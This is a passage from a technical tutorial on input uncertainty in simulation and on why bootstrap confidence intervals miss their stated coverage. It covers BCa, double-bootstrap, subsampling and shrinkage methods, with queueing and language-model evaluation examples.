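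Often the analyst cannot collect more data, because the system may no longer exist or every record may already have been used. Xie and colleagues point out that knowing input uncertainty is large and irreducible is still useful, because decision makers can then treat the result with caution. When data are plentiful, the analyst can keep collecting until input uncertainty no longer matters. The 2014 tutorial by Song and colleagues describes Freimer and Schruben's procedure for this, which stops when a statistical test no longer detects any effect of the estimated inputs. The test can also miss an effect because the runs are few and noisy, so a direct estimate of V/s is a safer guide.

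### Which input to measure

Most models have several inputs, and some contribute much more to V² than others. If the inputs are independent and input i has nᵢ observations, its influence function gᵢ contributes separately:

V² ≈ Var[g₁(X₁)]/n₁ + … + Var[gₘ(Xₘ)]/nₘ.

Lam and Qian prove this under the same conditions as before. An input can have a large share because the output is sensitive to it, its values vary widely, or the analyst has few observations of it. Sensitivity alone is therefore a poor guide to which inputs she should collect more data on. She can estimate one input's share by resampling its data while keeping the other estimated distributions fixed.

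In the queue, service times account for 1.25 of the total V² of 2.05, or 61%, and gaps between arrivals for 39%. One more observation reduces V² by approximately the input's contribution divided by its current sample size, which is 0.0025 for a service time and 0.0016 for a gap. If both take the same effort to record, she should start with service times, but not collect them for long, because each new observation reduces the value of the next. The best split of 1,000 observations is proportional to the standard deviations of the inputs' influence functions, 25 and 20, which gives 556 service times and 444 gaps. This lowers V² only slightly, from 2.05 with an equal split to 2.025.

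The shares can be much less even. Song and colleagues describe a fast-food chain considering a remote call centre to take drive-through orders. The chain wants customers to wait less than 1.5 seconds on average before an agent greets them. A simulation of seven stores and four agents, with 1,000 runs, gave a mean wait of 0.99 seconds and a conventional 95% interval of ±0.04, well below the limit. But γ was 17.48, and by the coverage formula, an interval that leaves out this much input variance contains the true mean about 9% of the time. The corrected interval ran from 0.36 to 1.62 seconds, which extends above the chain's limit.

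The model had nine inputs: the gaps between arrivals at each of the seven stores, the time an agent takes to complete an order, and the time a car takes to pull up to the order board. The analysts had only 150 order-taking times, and these accounted for 91% of the input variance. The sample of pull-up times was even smaller, at 70, but contributed only 0.3% because the times were short and hardly affected the wait. Recording another 150 order-taking times would reduce V by about 26%. Doubling the samples for all eight other inputs would take 2,424 new observations and reduce V by about 2%.

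When the analysts added more order-taking times, γ fell and it became clearer that the corrected interval included 1.5 seconds. Song and colleagues conclude that the chain might consider five agents instead of four, a different decision from the one the original interval supported. The "real" data came from known exponential distributions, so the example demonstrates the method but does not record an actual chain's decision. The 2024 *Introductory Tutorial* on simulation optimisation cites a real case, work with General Motors that used a consumer survey to estimate how buyers value different vehicles. These estimates were the largest source of uncertainty in the predicted market share.

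Adding the inputs' shares gives the total variance only to a first approximation. In the queue, an error in the arrival rate affects the output more when the analyst has also underestimated the service rate, and this interaction can't be assigned to either input alone. It is negligible with 500 observations but can matter with 20. Adding the shares also gives the wrong total if the inputs are dependent, for example if servers work faster when the queue is long. The analyst then has to treat the related quantities as one joint input, with a single influence function and share of the variance.

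## Why bootstrap intervals miss their stated coverage

Bootstrap methods account for input uncertainty by resampling the data, either to estimate the input variance or to take an interval directly from the quantiles of the resampled estimates. With either approach, coverage can still be well below the stated level.

### What the bootstrap assumes

Let F* be the distribution that the analyst estimates from one bootstrap sample, as she estimated F̂ from the original data. The bootstrap uses the resampled error, θ(F*) − θ(F̂), as a stand-in for the real error, θ(F̂) − θ(F₀). Four conditions justify this:

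1. F̂ resembles F₀ closely enough that resampled errors have about the same spread, bias and skewness as real ones.
2. θ is smooth, meaning that a small change in F produces a small and roughly proportional change in θ(F).
3. Each resample goes through the whole procedure that led from the data to the estimate.
4. There are enough resamples to locate the quantiles.

Song and colleagues express the requirements of resemblance and smoothness as a limit. As n grows, the real error and the resampled error, each multiplied by √n, must approach the same normal distribution, with mean zero and positive variance. Most outputs meet this condition, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether 50 or 5,000 observations are enough.

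Using enough resamples is the easiest condition to satisfy, since it only takes computing. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that it takes about 15,000 resamples to be 95% sure that the estimated 2.5% quantile lies between the 2.25% and 2.75% points. He suggests 10,000 for routine use. Using fewer mainly makes some intervals too wide and others too narrow, with little effect on average coverage. More resamples don't help with the other three conditions, because every resample is drawn from the same F̂.

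### Variation that the resamples leave out

Barton and Rhodes-Leader advise simulation analysts to decide first what the sample and the statistic are. An analyst who resamples her run outputs instead of the input data measures only run-to-run noise. If Barton and Schruben's analyst had bootstrapped her ten run averages, her interval would have been no wider than the textbook interval, which missed the true value 79% of the time.

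*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes an evaluation framework that resamples the evaluation examples and recomputes the metric each time, without retraining the model. Like any bootstrap of test losses alone, this suits the risk of one trained model but not the expected risk over training sets, because it leaves out the variation from training. An analyst who selects features on the full data set and then resamples only the final fit also leaves out a source of variation, since other data might have led her to choose different features.

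A bootstrap also leaves out variation when it resamples related observations as if they were independent. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied text classifiers whose test data contain several texts from each person. A classifier may suit one person's style better than another's, so texts by the same person are not independent. If each person contributes k texts and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between people, the true variance of the score is about 1 + ρ(k − 1) times what it would be if the texts were independent.

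In Anglin's simulations, ρ was about 0.1. With three texts per person, the variance is 1.2 times as large, so an interval that ignores the grouping should have about 93% coverage. Anglin measured about 92% for a bootstrap that resampled individual texts. With 30 texts per person, the factor is 3.9 and the predicted coverage is 68%. A hierarchical bootstrap addresses this by drawing people at random and then drawing texts from each of them. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, a version of this method had 94.7% coverage. Drawing people but keeping all their texts gave 91.7%.

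### Small samples

Even for the mean of normally distributed data, percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. The variance of the empirical distribution is (n − 1)/n times the usual unbiased estimate, so with ten observations the bootstrap standard error is about 5% too small. A 95% percentile interval also extends only about 1.96 standard errors on each side, instead of the 2.26 given by the t distribution, which accounts for error in the estimated standard deviation.

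Together, these make the interval about 82% as wide as the t interval, which has exactly 95% coverage in this case. Hesterberg calculates that the narrower interval misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side, so its coverage is about 90%. Coverage is about 85% with five observations, 93% with 20 and 94% with 80. Hesterberg therefore considers it backwards to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

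A simple correction is to use more extreme quantiles. For ten observations, Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval runs from the 0.86% to the 99.14% quantile instead of from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile. This greatly improves coverage, although coverage remains poor with only five observations.

Bootstrap intervals can fall short of their stated coverage even when the total sample is large. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare cheating that divided the population into many strata and sampled two people from each. Resampling within strata of two makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2), which reduces 95% coverage to about 83% however many strata there are. In a simulation, the bootstrap can likewise understate the input variance when the most influential input has only a few observations, even if the others have thousands.

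### Bias

An estimate is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the target. Suppose that it is normally distributed and on average b standard errors too high. A symmetric interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side then has coverage

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b).

If θ̂ is b standard errors too high on average and the bootstrap reproduces this bias exactly, the resampled estimates are centred b standard errors above θ̂. The percentile interval uses their quantiles directly, so its centre is 2b standard errors too high on average. The basic interval reflects those quantiles around θ̂, which puts its centre b standard errors below θ̂ and removes the bias.

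| Bias in standard errors | Symmetric interval | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 83% | 95% |
| 1 | 83% | 48% | 95% |
| 2 | 48% | 2% | 95% |

One of Hesterberg's examples is R², the share of variance that a regression explains. It tends to be too high because least squares chooses the coefficients to maximise it. With 100 cases and five features, R² was 0.566, and the resampled values averaged 0.585 with a standard error of 0.057. The estimated bias is the difference, 0.019, or about a third of a standard error. By the formula, a symmetric interval would have about 94% coverage and a percentile interval about 90%.

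For a smooth θ, the bias typically shrinks like 1/n and the standard error like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves their ratio, b. Vahdat and Shashaani point out that studies of input uncertainty often assume the bias is zero, which is true in the limit but can be badly wrong for small samples. The basic interval's advantage also depends on the bias showing up in the bootstrap resamples. If an analyst fits a straight line to curved data, the resampled lines scatter around the original line and give no sign that it is wrong.

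### Skewed outputs

When the estimate is skewed but unbiased, the percentile interval does better than the basic one. Hesterberg compares two cases in which the resampled estimates look almost the same but the correct intervals differ greatly. In one, the estimate is normal with a bias of 0.2 standard errors. In the other, it is the unbiased mean of skewed data and follows a gamma distribution with skewness 2/3. These are the limits of the 90% intervals, in standard errors from θ̂:

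| Cause of the asymmetry | Percentile interval | Correct interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.44 to +1.84 | −1.84 to +1.44 |
| Skewness | −1.43 to +1.81 | −1.13 to +2.75 |

Reflecting the percentile interval corrects the error from bias, which makes the interval extend too far up, but worsens the error from skewness, which keeps it from extending far enough. Under skewness, a sample with few large values has a low mean and a small standard deviation, so its standard error is too small in exactly the cases where the interval should extend far above the estimate. This breaks the first condition, because the spread of the resampled errors depends on which sample the analyst drew.

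The effect fades slowly as the sample grows. Hesterberg asks how many observations a 95% interval for the mean of exponential data needs to miss between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. The percentile interval needs about 2,400, the basic interval more than 8,000, and the bootstrap-t interval only about 100. The bootstrap-t interval divides each resampled error by a standard error computed from the same resample. But many simulation outputs have no formula for that standard error, so the analyst would need a second level of resampling to estimate it.

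Busy queues produce this kind of skewness. Song and colleagues simulated a single-server queue with room for ten customers, a traffic intensity of 0.9 and input samples of 100. With 50 runs per resample, nominal 95% intervals covered the true mean time in the system 84% of the time with the basic method and 97% with the percentile method. Both methods' intervals had the same average width. The resampled means had a long upper tail, which the basic method reflects downwards. Its upper limit was therefore too close to the estimate and often fell below the true mean when the estimate was low.

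Barton and Rhodes-Leader found a similar gap for a bank with five tellers. Over an eight-hour day, one customer arrives per minute on average, and service takes an average of 4.5 minutes. The target is the 95% quantile of the daily average waiting time, the level that only one day in 20 exceeds. They generated 100 samples of 200 simulated days and bootstrapped the days in each. The true input distributions were known, so this tested the interval methods but not input uncertainty. Coverage was 83% for the basic interval and 93% for the percentile interval, again with equal average widths, and 89% for a conventional interval based on the normal distribution. The standard error of the 83% figure is nearly 4 percentage points, so the basic interval clearly falls short of its stated coverage, but the percentile interval could have the coverage stated for it.

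### Outputs near a boundary

Bootstrap intervals for accuracy can fall below their stated coverage when a good model is given a short test, because its score will often be 100%, the maximum. Suppose a model answers 95% of all possible questions correctly and the test has 15 questions. The model makes no mistakes in 46% of such tests. Every resample is then also perfect, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to 100% and misses the true accuracy. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 54%, and choosing different quantiles would not help, because they all equal 100% in these cases.

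Studies of language-model evaluation confirm that this is a practical problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared interval methods on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions. In the small data sets, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, had close to nominal coverage. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested a wider range of bootstrap methods and found that most undercovered. When two systems answered the same pass-or-fail questions, no method reached nominal coverage for the difference between them, even with 100 questions. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for smaller tests.

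Anglin proposes a correction that keeps the bootstrap usable for metrics without a simple formula. Before resampling, the analyst adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data. In the example with 15 correct answers, this gives a 95% interval from 82% to 100%. For F1, a score that combines a classifier's precision and recall, the analyst adds one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. In Anglin's simulations of a category that made up 10% of the texts, ordinary percentile intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, while the corrected intervals almost always had coverage close to 95%.

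A boundary can also come from good design. If engineers have tuned a system to nearly its best performance, almost any error in the estimated inputs makes the simulated system look worse than the real one. Barton and Rhodes-Leader represent this with the function

θ = 100(x − 1)²,

where x is an input parameter and lower values of θ are better. The analyst estimates x from n normal observations with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there is no run-to-run noise. When the true x is 0.60, far from the optimum, basic and percentile intervals both have between 92% and 96% coverage. When it is 0.99, so that θ = 0.01, the basic interval's coverage is 82% with 50 observations, 72% with 100 and 71% with 200. The percentile interval stays at 96% to 97%.

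The basic interval gets worse with more data because its upper limit is 2θ̂ minus a positive number. If θ̂ is below 0.005, the upper limit is below the true value of 0.01 and the interval misses. This happens when the estimate of x is within 0.007 of the optimum, which has a 19% probability with 50 observations and a 30% probability with 200. Coverage recovers only when the sample is large enough to distinguish 0.99 from 1 reliably.

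The percentile interval's good performance depends on the true x being slightly away from the optimum. If x is exactly 1, the target is zero and every resampled output is above it, so the percentile interval never contains it. At x = 0.9986 with 50 observations, its coverage is about 67%. The function is smooth, but its slope is zero at the optimum, so the input variance is zero to a first approximation and the normal limit no longer applies.

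### Repeated cases in training and test data

A bootstrap sample of n cases leaves out any particular case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. On average, the sample therefore contains only about 63% of the original cases, some of them several times. This hardly matters for a mean, but it does affect a learning algorithm.

First, each resampled model is trained on fewer distinct cases. In the regression example, a resample of 100 cases contains about 63 distinct ones. The expected risk is 1.25σ² for a model trained on 100 cases but 1.48σ² for one trained on 63, and the uneven weights of the repeated cases raise the risk slightly more. Resampled models therefore tend to have higher risk than the model the analyst is evaluating.

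Second, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and the test data. Suppose an analyst draws a resample of 100 cases, trains on 90 of them and tests on the other ten. About 60% of her test cases will also be in the training data. An algorithm that copies the label of the nearest training case would predict all of these correctly, even if the labels were coin flips. She would then measure an error rate of about 20% when the true rate is 50%.

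These two effects push the estimated error in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Testing each model only on cases that its resample left out prevents the leak but doesn't restore the missing training cases. Vahdat and Shashaani note that testing this way partly removes the downward bias of bootstrap error estimates but takes considerable computation.

### Procedures that are not smooth

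The standard example of bootstrap failure is estimating a maximum. Suppose service times are uniformly distributed between zero and an unknown upper limit, and the analyst estimates the limit by the longest recorded time. About 63% of resamples include that time, so most resampled estimates equal the original estimate, and none is higher. The true limit is always higher than the original estimate, so the percentile interval has zero coverage even with a million observations. The basic interval extends above the estimate and contains the true limit about seven times in eight.

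Bootstrapped regression coefficients can become unstable when a category is rare. If only five cases belong to it, about 12% of resamples contain just one or two of them, and nearly 1% contain none. The software then either fails or, Hesterberg warns, produces wildly variable coefficients without warning the user. He recommends keeping the features fixed and resampling only the residuals, so that every resample contains all five cases. Simulations of a busy queue have a similar weakness, since some resamples make the queue unstable.

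Decision trees can change abruptly when a few training cases change. This harms bootstrap intervals less when the target is an average over many training samples or many runs. Vahdat and Shashaani use this distinction by assuming that the expected output is a smooth function of the input distribution F, but not that each individual output is.

### BCa intervals

Bradley Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the resampled estimates but changes which quantiles the analyst uses. It requires two numbers. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile that corresponds to the share of resampled estimates below θ̂, so it is zero when that share is half. The acceleration a describes how the standard error changes with the estimate. The analyst calculates it as the skewness of the observations' influence values divided by 6√n. For a limit at level p with normal quantile z,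 she uses the level

p′ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).

If a normal estimate has a bias of half a standard error, about 31% of resampled estimates are below θ̂, so z₀ is −0.5, while a is zero. BCa replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles with the 0.15% and 83% quantiles, which removes both the bias in the estimate and the equal bias added by resampling. In Hesterberg's gamma example, z₀ and a are both about 0.11, and a 90% interval uses the 11.5% and 98.9% quantiles instead of the 5% and 95% ones. This gives limits of −1.13 and +2.75, exactly the correct interval.

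The analyst has to estimate z₀ and a. The usual way to estimate a is to recompute θ̂ with each observation left out in turn, which in a simulation requires n more sets of runs. The estimates are also poor in small samples, and BCa doesn't correct for the missing factor of (n − 1)/n. In the bank example, BCa's coverage was 93%, the same as the percentile interval's.

The BCa calculation often failed to produce an interval for the near-optimal system. A likely reason is that almost all resampled outputs are above θ̂ when the estimate of x is close to 1. If only 10% are below θ̂, the adjusted lower level is about three in a million, which is far too extreme to estimate from a few thousand resamples.

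### The double bootstrap

The double bootstrap finds the right quantiles by experiment. The analyst draws B resamples, then K further resamples from each. Within this experiment θ̂ is the true value, so she can check how often the percentile interval covers it. For each of the B resamples, she records the share Q of its K inner estimates that are below θ̂. If the percentile method were correct, 95% of these shares would be between 0.025 and 0.975. If not, she uses the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the shares as the levels for her actual interval.

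When the bias is half a standard error, this procedure gives the same 0.15% and 83% levels as BCa, without a formula for the bias or skewness. Its coverage was 94% in the bank example and 96% to 97% for the near-optimal system with x = 0.99. Analysts can also use nested resamples to estimate the bias itself.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Barton and Rhodes-Leader cite a recommendation of B = 1,999 and K = 246, which requires 491,754 inner estimates, or nearly five million simulation runs if each estimate takes ten. This is much less of a problem when the analyst is only resampling outputs she already has, as in the bank example, because she needs no new runs.

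### Resampling fewer than n observations

In m-out-of-n resampling, also called subsampling, each resample contains only m < n observations. If m is much smaller than n, the difference between F̂ and F₀ is small compared with the sampling error at size m, so drawing m observations from F̂ is almost like drawing them from F₀. This can work even when θ is not smooth. With 1,000 service times and resamples of 30, only about 3% of resamples include the longest recorded time, compared with 63% of full-size resamples, so the estimates no longer pile up at θ̂.

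The resampled errors are those of a sample of size m, and the analyst has to rescale them to size n. She multiplies them by √(m/n) for a mean but by m/n for the maximum of uniform data, so she needs to know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. She also has to choose m. In theory, m must grow and m/n must shrink towards zero as n increases, but this is little guidance for a single data set.

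Barton and Rhodes-Leader got their best coverage with large resamples, such as m = 0.9n. Subsampling with percentile limits had 95% coverage in the bank example and 96% to 97% for the near-optimal system with x = 0.99. They conclude that it appears to be the best choice because the double bootstrap takes so much computation. However, it improved on the ordinary percentile interval by at most 2 points, which is within the sampling error of the bank experiment. Its intervals were also about 5% wider when x was 0.60, which is roughly the widening expected from making resamples a tenth smaller without rescaling. The results are therefore good evidence that the basic interval is a poor choice for such outputs, but they only weakly support subsampling in particular.

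### Intervals that cover too often

Bootstrap intervals can overcover when the analyst makes only a few runs on each resample, because run-to-run noise can make the intervals much too wide. In Song and colleagues' queue with a traffic intensity of 0.9 and samples of 100, five runs per resample gave 99% coverage for the basic interval and 100% for the percentile interval. The basic interval's coverage fell to 92% with 20 runs and 84% with 50, because the smaller extra width from noise offset less of the error from skewness.

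## Separating input uncertainty from run-to-run noise

An analyst can remove the extra width that run-to-run noise adds to a bootstrap interval by making enough runs on each resample to average the noise out. Estimating how much of the spread between resamples comes from noise and removing that part usually takes less computing.

### The nested bootstrap

The nested bootstrap repeats two steps B times. For resample j, the analyst

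1. bootstraps the data for each input to get a resampled distribution F*ⱼ;
2. runs the model R times with inputs from F*ⱼ and averages the outputs to get the resampled mean Ȳⱼ.

She also makes R₀ runs under F̂ itself and uses their average, Ȳ₀, as her point estimate. The whole procedure takes BR + R₀ runs.

Each resampled mean is θ(F*ⱼ) plus the average of R noise terms. By the variance decomposition used earlier, its variance over resamples is

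Var(Ȳⱼ) = V² + σ²/R,

where the variance of θ(F*) over resamples stands in for the true input variance V². If the output is roughly normal, a 95% percentile interval therefore extends about 1.96√(V² + σ²/R) on each side. When R₀ is large, the error of the point estimate has a standard deviation of only V, so 1.96V would be enough. The wider interval has

coverage = 2Φ(1.96√(1 + σ²/(RV²))) − 1.

When σ²/R equals V², the interval is 41% too wide and its coverage is 99.4%. When σ²/R is three times V², the interval is twice as wide as necessary and almost always contains the true value. Song and colleagues prove the same limit for the basic interval. The extra width would be appropriate if the point estimate also came from only R runs, but an analyst who has made R₀ runs would then lose most of the precision those runs provide. According to Lam and Qian, Barton and Schruben's early percentile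 intervals used a single run per resample, which maximizes the noise.

### Estimating the input variance

The runs within a resample share the same inputs, so they differ only through noise. This lets the analyst estimate the noise separately and subtract it. Let S_b² be the sample variance of the B resampled means, and let S_w² be the variance of the R outputs within a resample, averaged over all resamples. On average, S_b² equals V² + σ²/R and S_w² equals σ², so

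V̂² = S_b² − S_w²/R

is an unbiased estimate of the bootstrap variance. This is the analysis-of-variance estimator, which statisticians also use to separate differences between groups from differences within them. Each resample is a group here.

Suppose an analyst has 30 observations and uses B = 100 resamples with R = 10 runs each. The variance between the resampled means is 5, and the variance within resamples is 20. Then

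V̂² = 5 − 20/10 = 3.

If she averages 1,000 runs for the point estimate, the noise variance of that average is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and the 95% interval extends 1.96√(3 + 0.02) = 3.41 on each side. An interval that ignores input uncertainty extends only 1.96√0.02 = 0.28 on each side, and by the coverage formula for such intervals it would contain the true value about 13% of the time. If she skipped the subtraction, the half-width would be 1.96√5 = 4.38.

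The estimate V̂² is itself uncertain. Lam and Qian show that its standard error is approximately

√(2/B) × (V² + σ²/R),

which is 0.71 in this example. An error of two standard errors either way would change the half-width from 3.4 to about 2.5 or 4.1.

A more serious problem is that V̂² can be negative. Suppose the analyst had 3,000 observations instead of 30, which would reduce V² to about 0.03. The variance between resampled means would be about 2.03, of which 2 is noise, and the standard error of V̂² would be 0.29, almost ten times V² itself. V̂² would be negative in nearly half of such experiments. Barton and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing a negative estimate with zero, which gives the conventional interval that leaves out input uncertainty.

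### Shrinkage intervals

An interval built from V̂² is symmetric around the point estimate, so it suits a skewed output poorly. Percentile intervals reflect the skewness but include the run-to-run noise. Barton and colleagues therefore adapted a technique from Davison and Hinkley's 1997 textbook on the bootstrap. The technique moves the resampled means closer together until their variance is V², then takes their quantiles as usual.

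The shrinkage factor c satisfies

(1 − c)² = V²/(V² + σ²/R),

apart from a small correction for finite B. In the example, 1 − c = √(3/5) = 0.77, so c is about 0.23. There are two ways to apply it:

- Sample shrinkage replaces each resampled mean Ȳⱼ with c times the grand mean of all the resampled means plus (1 − c)Ȳⱼ. A resampled mean that was 4 units above the grand mean ends up about 3.1 units above it. The percentile or basic interval then uses the quantiles of the shrunken means.
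- Quantile shrinkage leaves the resampled means alone and moves their quantiles towards the point estimate. The lower limit of the percentile version is cȲ₀ + (1 − c)q(α/2), and the upper limit uses q(1 − α/2) in the same way.

Both methods reduce the example's half-width from 4.38 to about 3.39 without any new runs. Their intervals always have the same width but are shifted from each other by c times the distance between the grand mean and Ȳ₀. For percentile intervals, sample shrinkage saves R₀ runs because it does not need Ȳ₀.

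Song and colleagues prove that shrunken basic intervals have asymptotically exact coverage and the smallest width that the normal limit allows. The proof requires R to grow in proportion to n and R₀ to grow faster than n, while B may grow at any rate. It allows noise to vary between resamples, which matters for queues because a resample with slow service also produces more erratic runs. For percentile versions, the proof also requires the output to be symmetric, at least after some increasing transformation.

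The estimate of c is the weak point. When V̂² is negative, the estimated c is 1, every shrunken mean equals the grand mean, and the sample-shrinkage interval has zero width. To prevent this, Song and colleagues draw B of the resamples with replacement, keeping the R outputs from each resample together, and recalculate c. They repeat this 1,000 times and replace the original estimate with the 2.5% quantile of the results. This lower limit shrinks the interval less, so errors in c tend to make the interval too wide instead of too narrow. Calculating it requires no more simulation. As a rule of thumb, they suggest shrinking a percentile interval when the lower limit exceeds 0.2.

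Barton and colleagues also proposed a hierarchical bootstrap, which cannot collapse in this way. The analyst adds simulated noise to each resampled mean a second time, measures how far the quantiles move outwards, and moves the original quantiles inwards by that distance. In the example, the second addition raises the standard deviation of the resampled means from √5 = 2.24 to √7 = 2.65. Subtracting this increase from 2.24 gives 1.83, slightly more than the correct √3 = 1.73. The correction always leaves the interval somewhat too wide because each addition of noise widens the distribution less than the one before.

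### How well shrinkage works

The 2018 experiments used a queue with room for ten customers, samples of 100 or 1,000 observations, and a nominal level of 90%. With two runs per resample, ordinary percentile intervals covered the true value too often. Shrinkage intervals sometimes collapsed when there were few resamples and few runs per resample, because this early version had no safeguard. With 1,000 resamples of 40 runs each, the shrunken percentile interval had good coverage at both sample sizes, but the shrunken basic interval covered the true value too rarely with 100 observations. The basic hierarchical interval did well in all eight combinations of sample size, number of resamples and runs per resample.

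Song and colleagues tested the safeguarded version on the same type of queue at a nominal level of 95%. The table shows coverage at a traffic intensity of 0.9, with the average width in parentheses. Each figure comes from 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 resamples. The normal interval is the symmetric one based on V̂².

| n | Runs per resample | Percentile | Shrunken percentile (sample shrinkage) | Normal |
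|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100% (6.65) | 96.0% (3.53) | 85.9% (3.05) |
| 100 | 50 | 96.9% (3.60) | 92.7% (3.11) | 87.3% (3.11) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99.9% (2.31) | 95.8% (1.28) | 92.0% (1.15) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 96.2% (1.31) | 94.0% (1.16) | 92.4% (1.15) |

Shrinkage helps most when there are few runs per resample. It then nearly halves the interval's width and keeps coverage close to the stated 95%. With many runs there is little noise to remove, and shrinking can push coverage slightly below 95%. The sample-shrinkage percentile interval had coverage between 92.7% and 97.9% across all 24 settings in this experiment, including those with a traffic intensity of 0.7.

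The shrunken basic interval was much worse, with coverage between 77% and 94%. Like the ordinary basic interval, it handles skewed outputs poorly. Skewness also explains most of the normal interval's shortfall in coverage. A smaller part arises because this version omits the noise in the point estimate. At n = 1,000 with 50 runs per resample, that omission alone would reduce coverage to about 94%.

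A larger test used a network of 22 service stations with 112 unknown arrival rates and routing probabilities. With five customers recorded per run, the ordinary percentile interval had 100% coverage and an average width of 1.98, while the sample-shrinkage interval had 95.6% coverage and an average width of 0.77. With 400 customers per run, the lower limit for c fell to 0.20, and coverage was 96.4% for the ordinary interval but only 91.2% for the sample-shrinkage interval, which supports the rule of thumb.

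Song and colleagues also simulated a queue whose service times had two peaks. Shrunken percentile intervals from the empirical distributions had about 95% to 96% coverage. A parametric bootstrap that wrongly assumed exponential service times had at best 0.5% coverage. Removing run-to-run noise accurately therefore helps little if the analyst resamples from the wrong family of distributions.

### Why large samples need more runs

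More data makes V² smaller but leaves the noise in each run unchanged, so V² becomes harder to estimate. Dividing the standard error of V̂² by V² gives the relative error

√(2/B) × (1 + σ²/(RV²)).

Suppose the analyst has a budget of N = BR runs for estimating V². More resamples make the first factor smaller, and more runs per resample make the second smaller. Lam and Qian prove that the best compromise is

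R = σ²/V²,

at which point noise and input uncertainty contribute equally to the variance of each resampled mean. The relative error is then √(8σ²/(NV²)). In the worked example, the best R is about 7, and with 1,000 runs it gives a relative error of 23%. The analyst's choice of 10 runs per resample is nearly as good, at 24%.

Because V² shrinks like 1/n, N has to grow in proportion to n to keep the relative error constant, and faster than n to shrink it to zero. With 3,000 observations instead of 30, the analyst would need 100,000 runs to keep the error at 23%. The formula for R also requires V², which is unknown, so she has to guess it or run a pilot experiment.

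### Subsampling to save runs

Lam and Qian avoid this growth by drawing only m of the n observations in each resample. The purpose here is to save runs when the output is smooth, whereas an earlier section described this kind of subsampling as a remedy for outputs that are not smooth. Smaller resamples differ more from each other, so their differences are easier to distinguish from noise. The analyst applies the analysis-of-variance estimator to the subsampled outputs and multiplies the result by m/n. With several inputs, she takes the same fraction of each data set.

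With 3,000 observations and m = 30, the resampled means would vary about as much as they did in the original example. She would again find a variance of 5 between resamples and 20 within them, which gives 3. Multiplying by 30/3,000 gives V̂² = 0.03. With the same 1,000 runs, she can estimate this smaller variance with the same relative error of 24%. If she uses another 1,000 runs for the point estimate, the interval extends 1.96√(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.44 on each side.

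The number of runs now depends on m instead of n, so a small m is attractive. But the approximation that V² is inversely proportional to the sample size becomes worse in very small samples, with a relative error of order 1/m. The relative error from the finite number of runs is of order √(m/N). Balancing the two gives Lam and Qian's rule for dividing a fixed budget:

- choose m of order N^(1/3);
- choose R of the same order as m;
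- spend the rest of the budget on resamples, so that B = N/R.

This rule applies when N is at most of order n^(3/2). With a larger budget, the main error comes from the data, and any m between about √n and the smaller of N/n and n gives the same order of accuracy. The rule does not give the constants, which depend on the model. Lam and Qian found that an m of about 30 worked well.

Their test case was an initially empty queue in which the server works twice as fast as customers arrive. The target is the probability, about 0.182, that the twentieth customer waits more than two time units. The data contained twice as many gaps between arrivals as service times, and each subsample contained 30 service times and 60 gaps. Estimating V² took 1,000 runs (20 for each of 50 resamples), and the point estimate took another 500. Each row below summarises 1,000 nominal 95% intervals.

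| Service times | Full-size resamples: coverage | Negative V̂² | Subsamples: coverage | Negative V̂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 5 | 85.2% | 12 |
| 100 | 87.5% | 43 | 89.9% | 1 |
| 300 | 84.5% | 236 | 94.7% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 409 | 93.8% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 94.0% | 458 | 94.9% | 0 |

In the first row, the subsamples are as large as the data, so the two methods are identical and their coverage figures differ only by chance. Subsampling cannot correct the shortfall there, which comes from the small sample. Lam and Qian point out that full-size resampling's coverage in the last row, which is almost as good as subsampling's, is misleading. Nearly half of its variance estimates were negative and were set to zero, which makes the average estimate too high. Its interval widths had a mean of 0.113 and a standard deviation of 0.055, compared with 0.087 and 0.008 for subsampling.

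Using the average of all subsampled outputs as the point estimate would avoid the 500 separate runs, but it is risky because the bias of an output based on m observations is of order 1/m and doesn't shrink as n grows. When Lam and Qian tried it with subsamples of 7 service times and 15 gaps, the estimate was too high by about 0.033. Coverage fell from 93% with 100 service times to 81% with 2,000, as the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With subsamples of 30 service times and 60 gaps, the bias was only about 0.012 and coverage stayed near 94%.

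Subsampling needs far fewer runs than shrinkage for large data sets. The shrinkage experiment with n = 1,000 and R = 50 took about 52,000 runs per interval, while the subsampling experiment took 1,500. But subsampling only provides a variance, so the interval has to be symmetric. Quantiles of the subsampled outputs would be a poor substitute, because outputs based on 30 observations are usually more skewed than outputs based on thousands. Subsampling is therefore most useful when n is large enough for the normal approximation to hold, which is also when full-size resampling needs the most computation.

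### Ratios of two averages

So far, every run has given an unbiased estimate of the expected output. This fails when the output is a ratio of two expectations,

θ = E[Y]/E[A].

An average over only those runs in which some event happens has this form, with A equal to 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The long-run average of a queue that repeatedly empties also has this form, where A is the length of a cycle and Y is the total accumulated during it. Dividing the average of Y by the average of A gives a biased estimate when R is small. If the event has a 9% probability, there is about a 39% chance that it never happens in ten runs, in which case the average of A is zero and the estimate is undefined.

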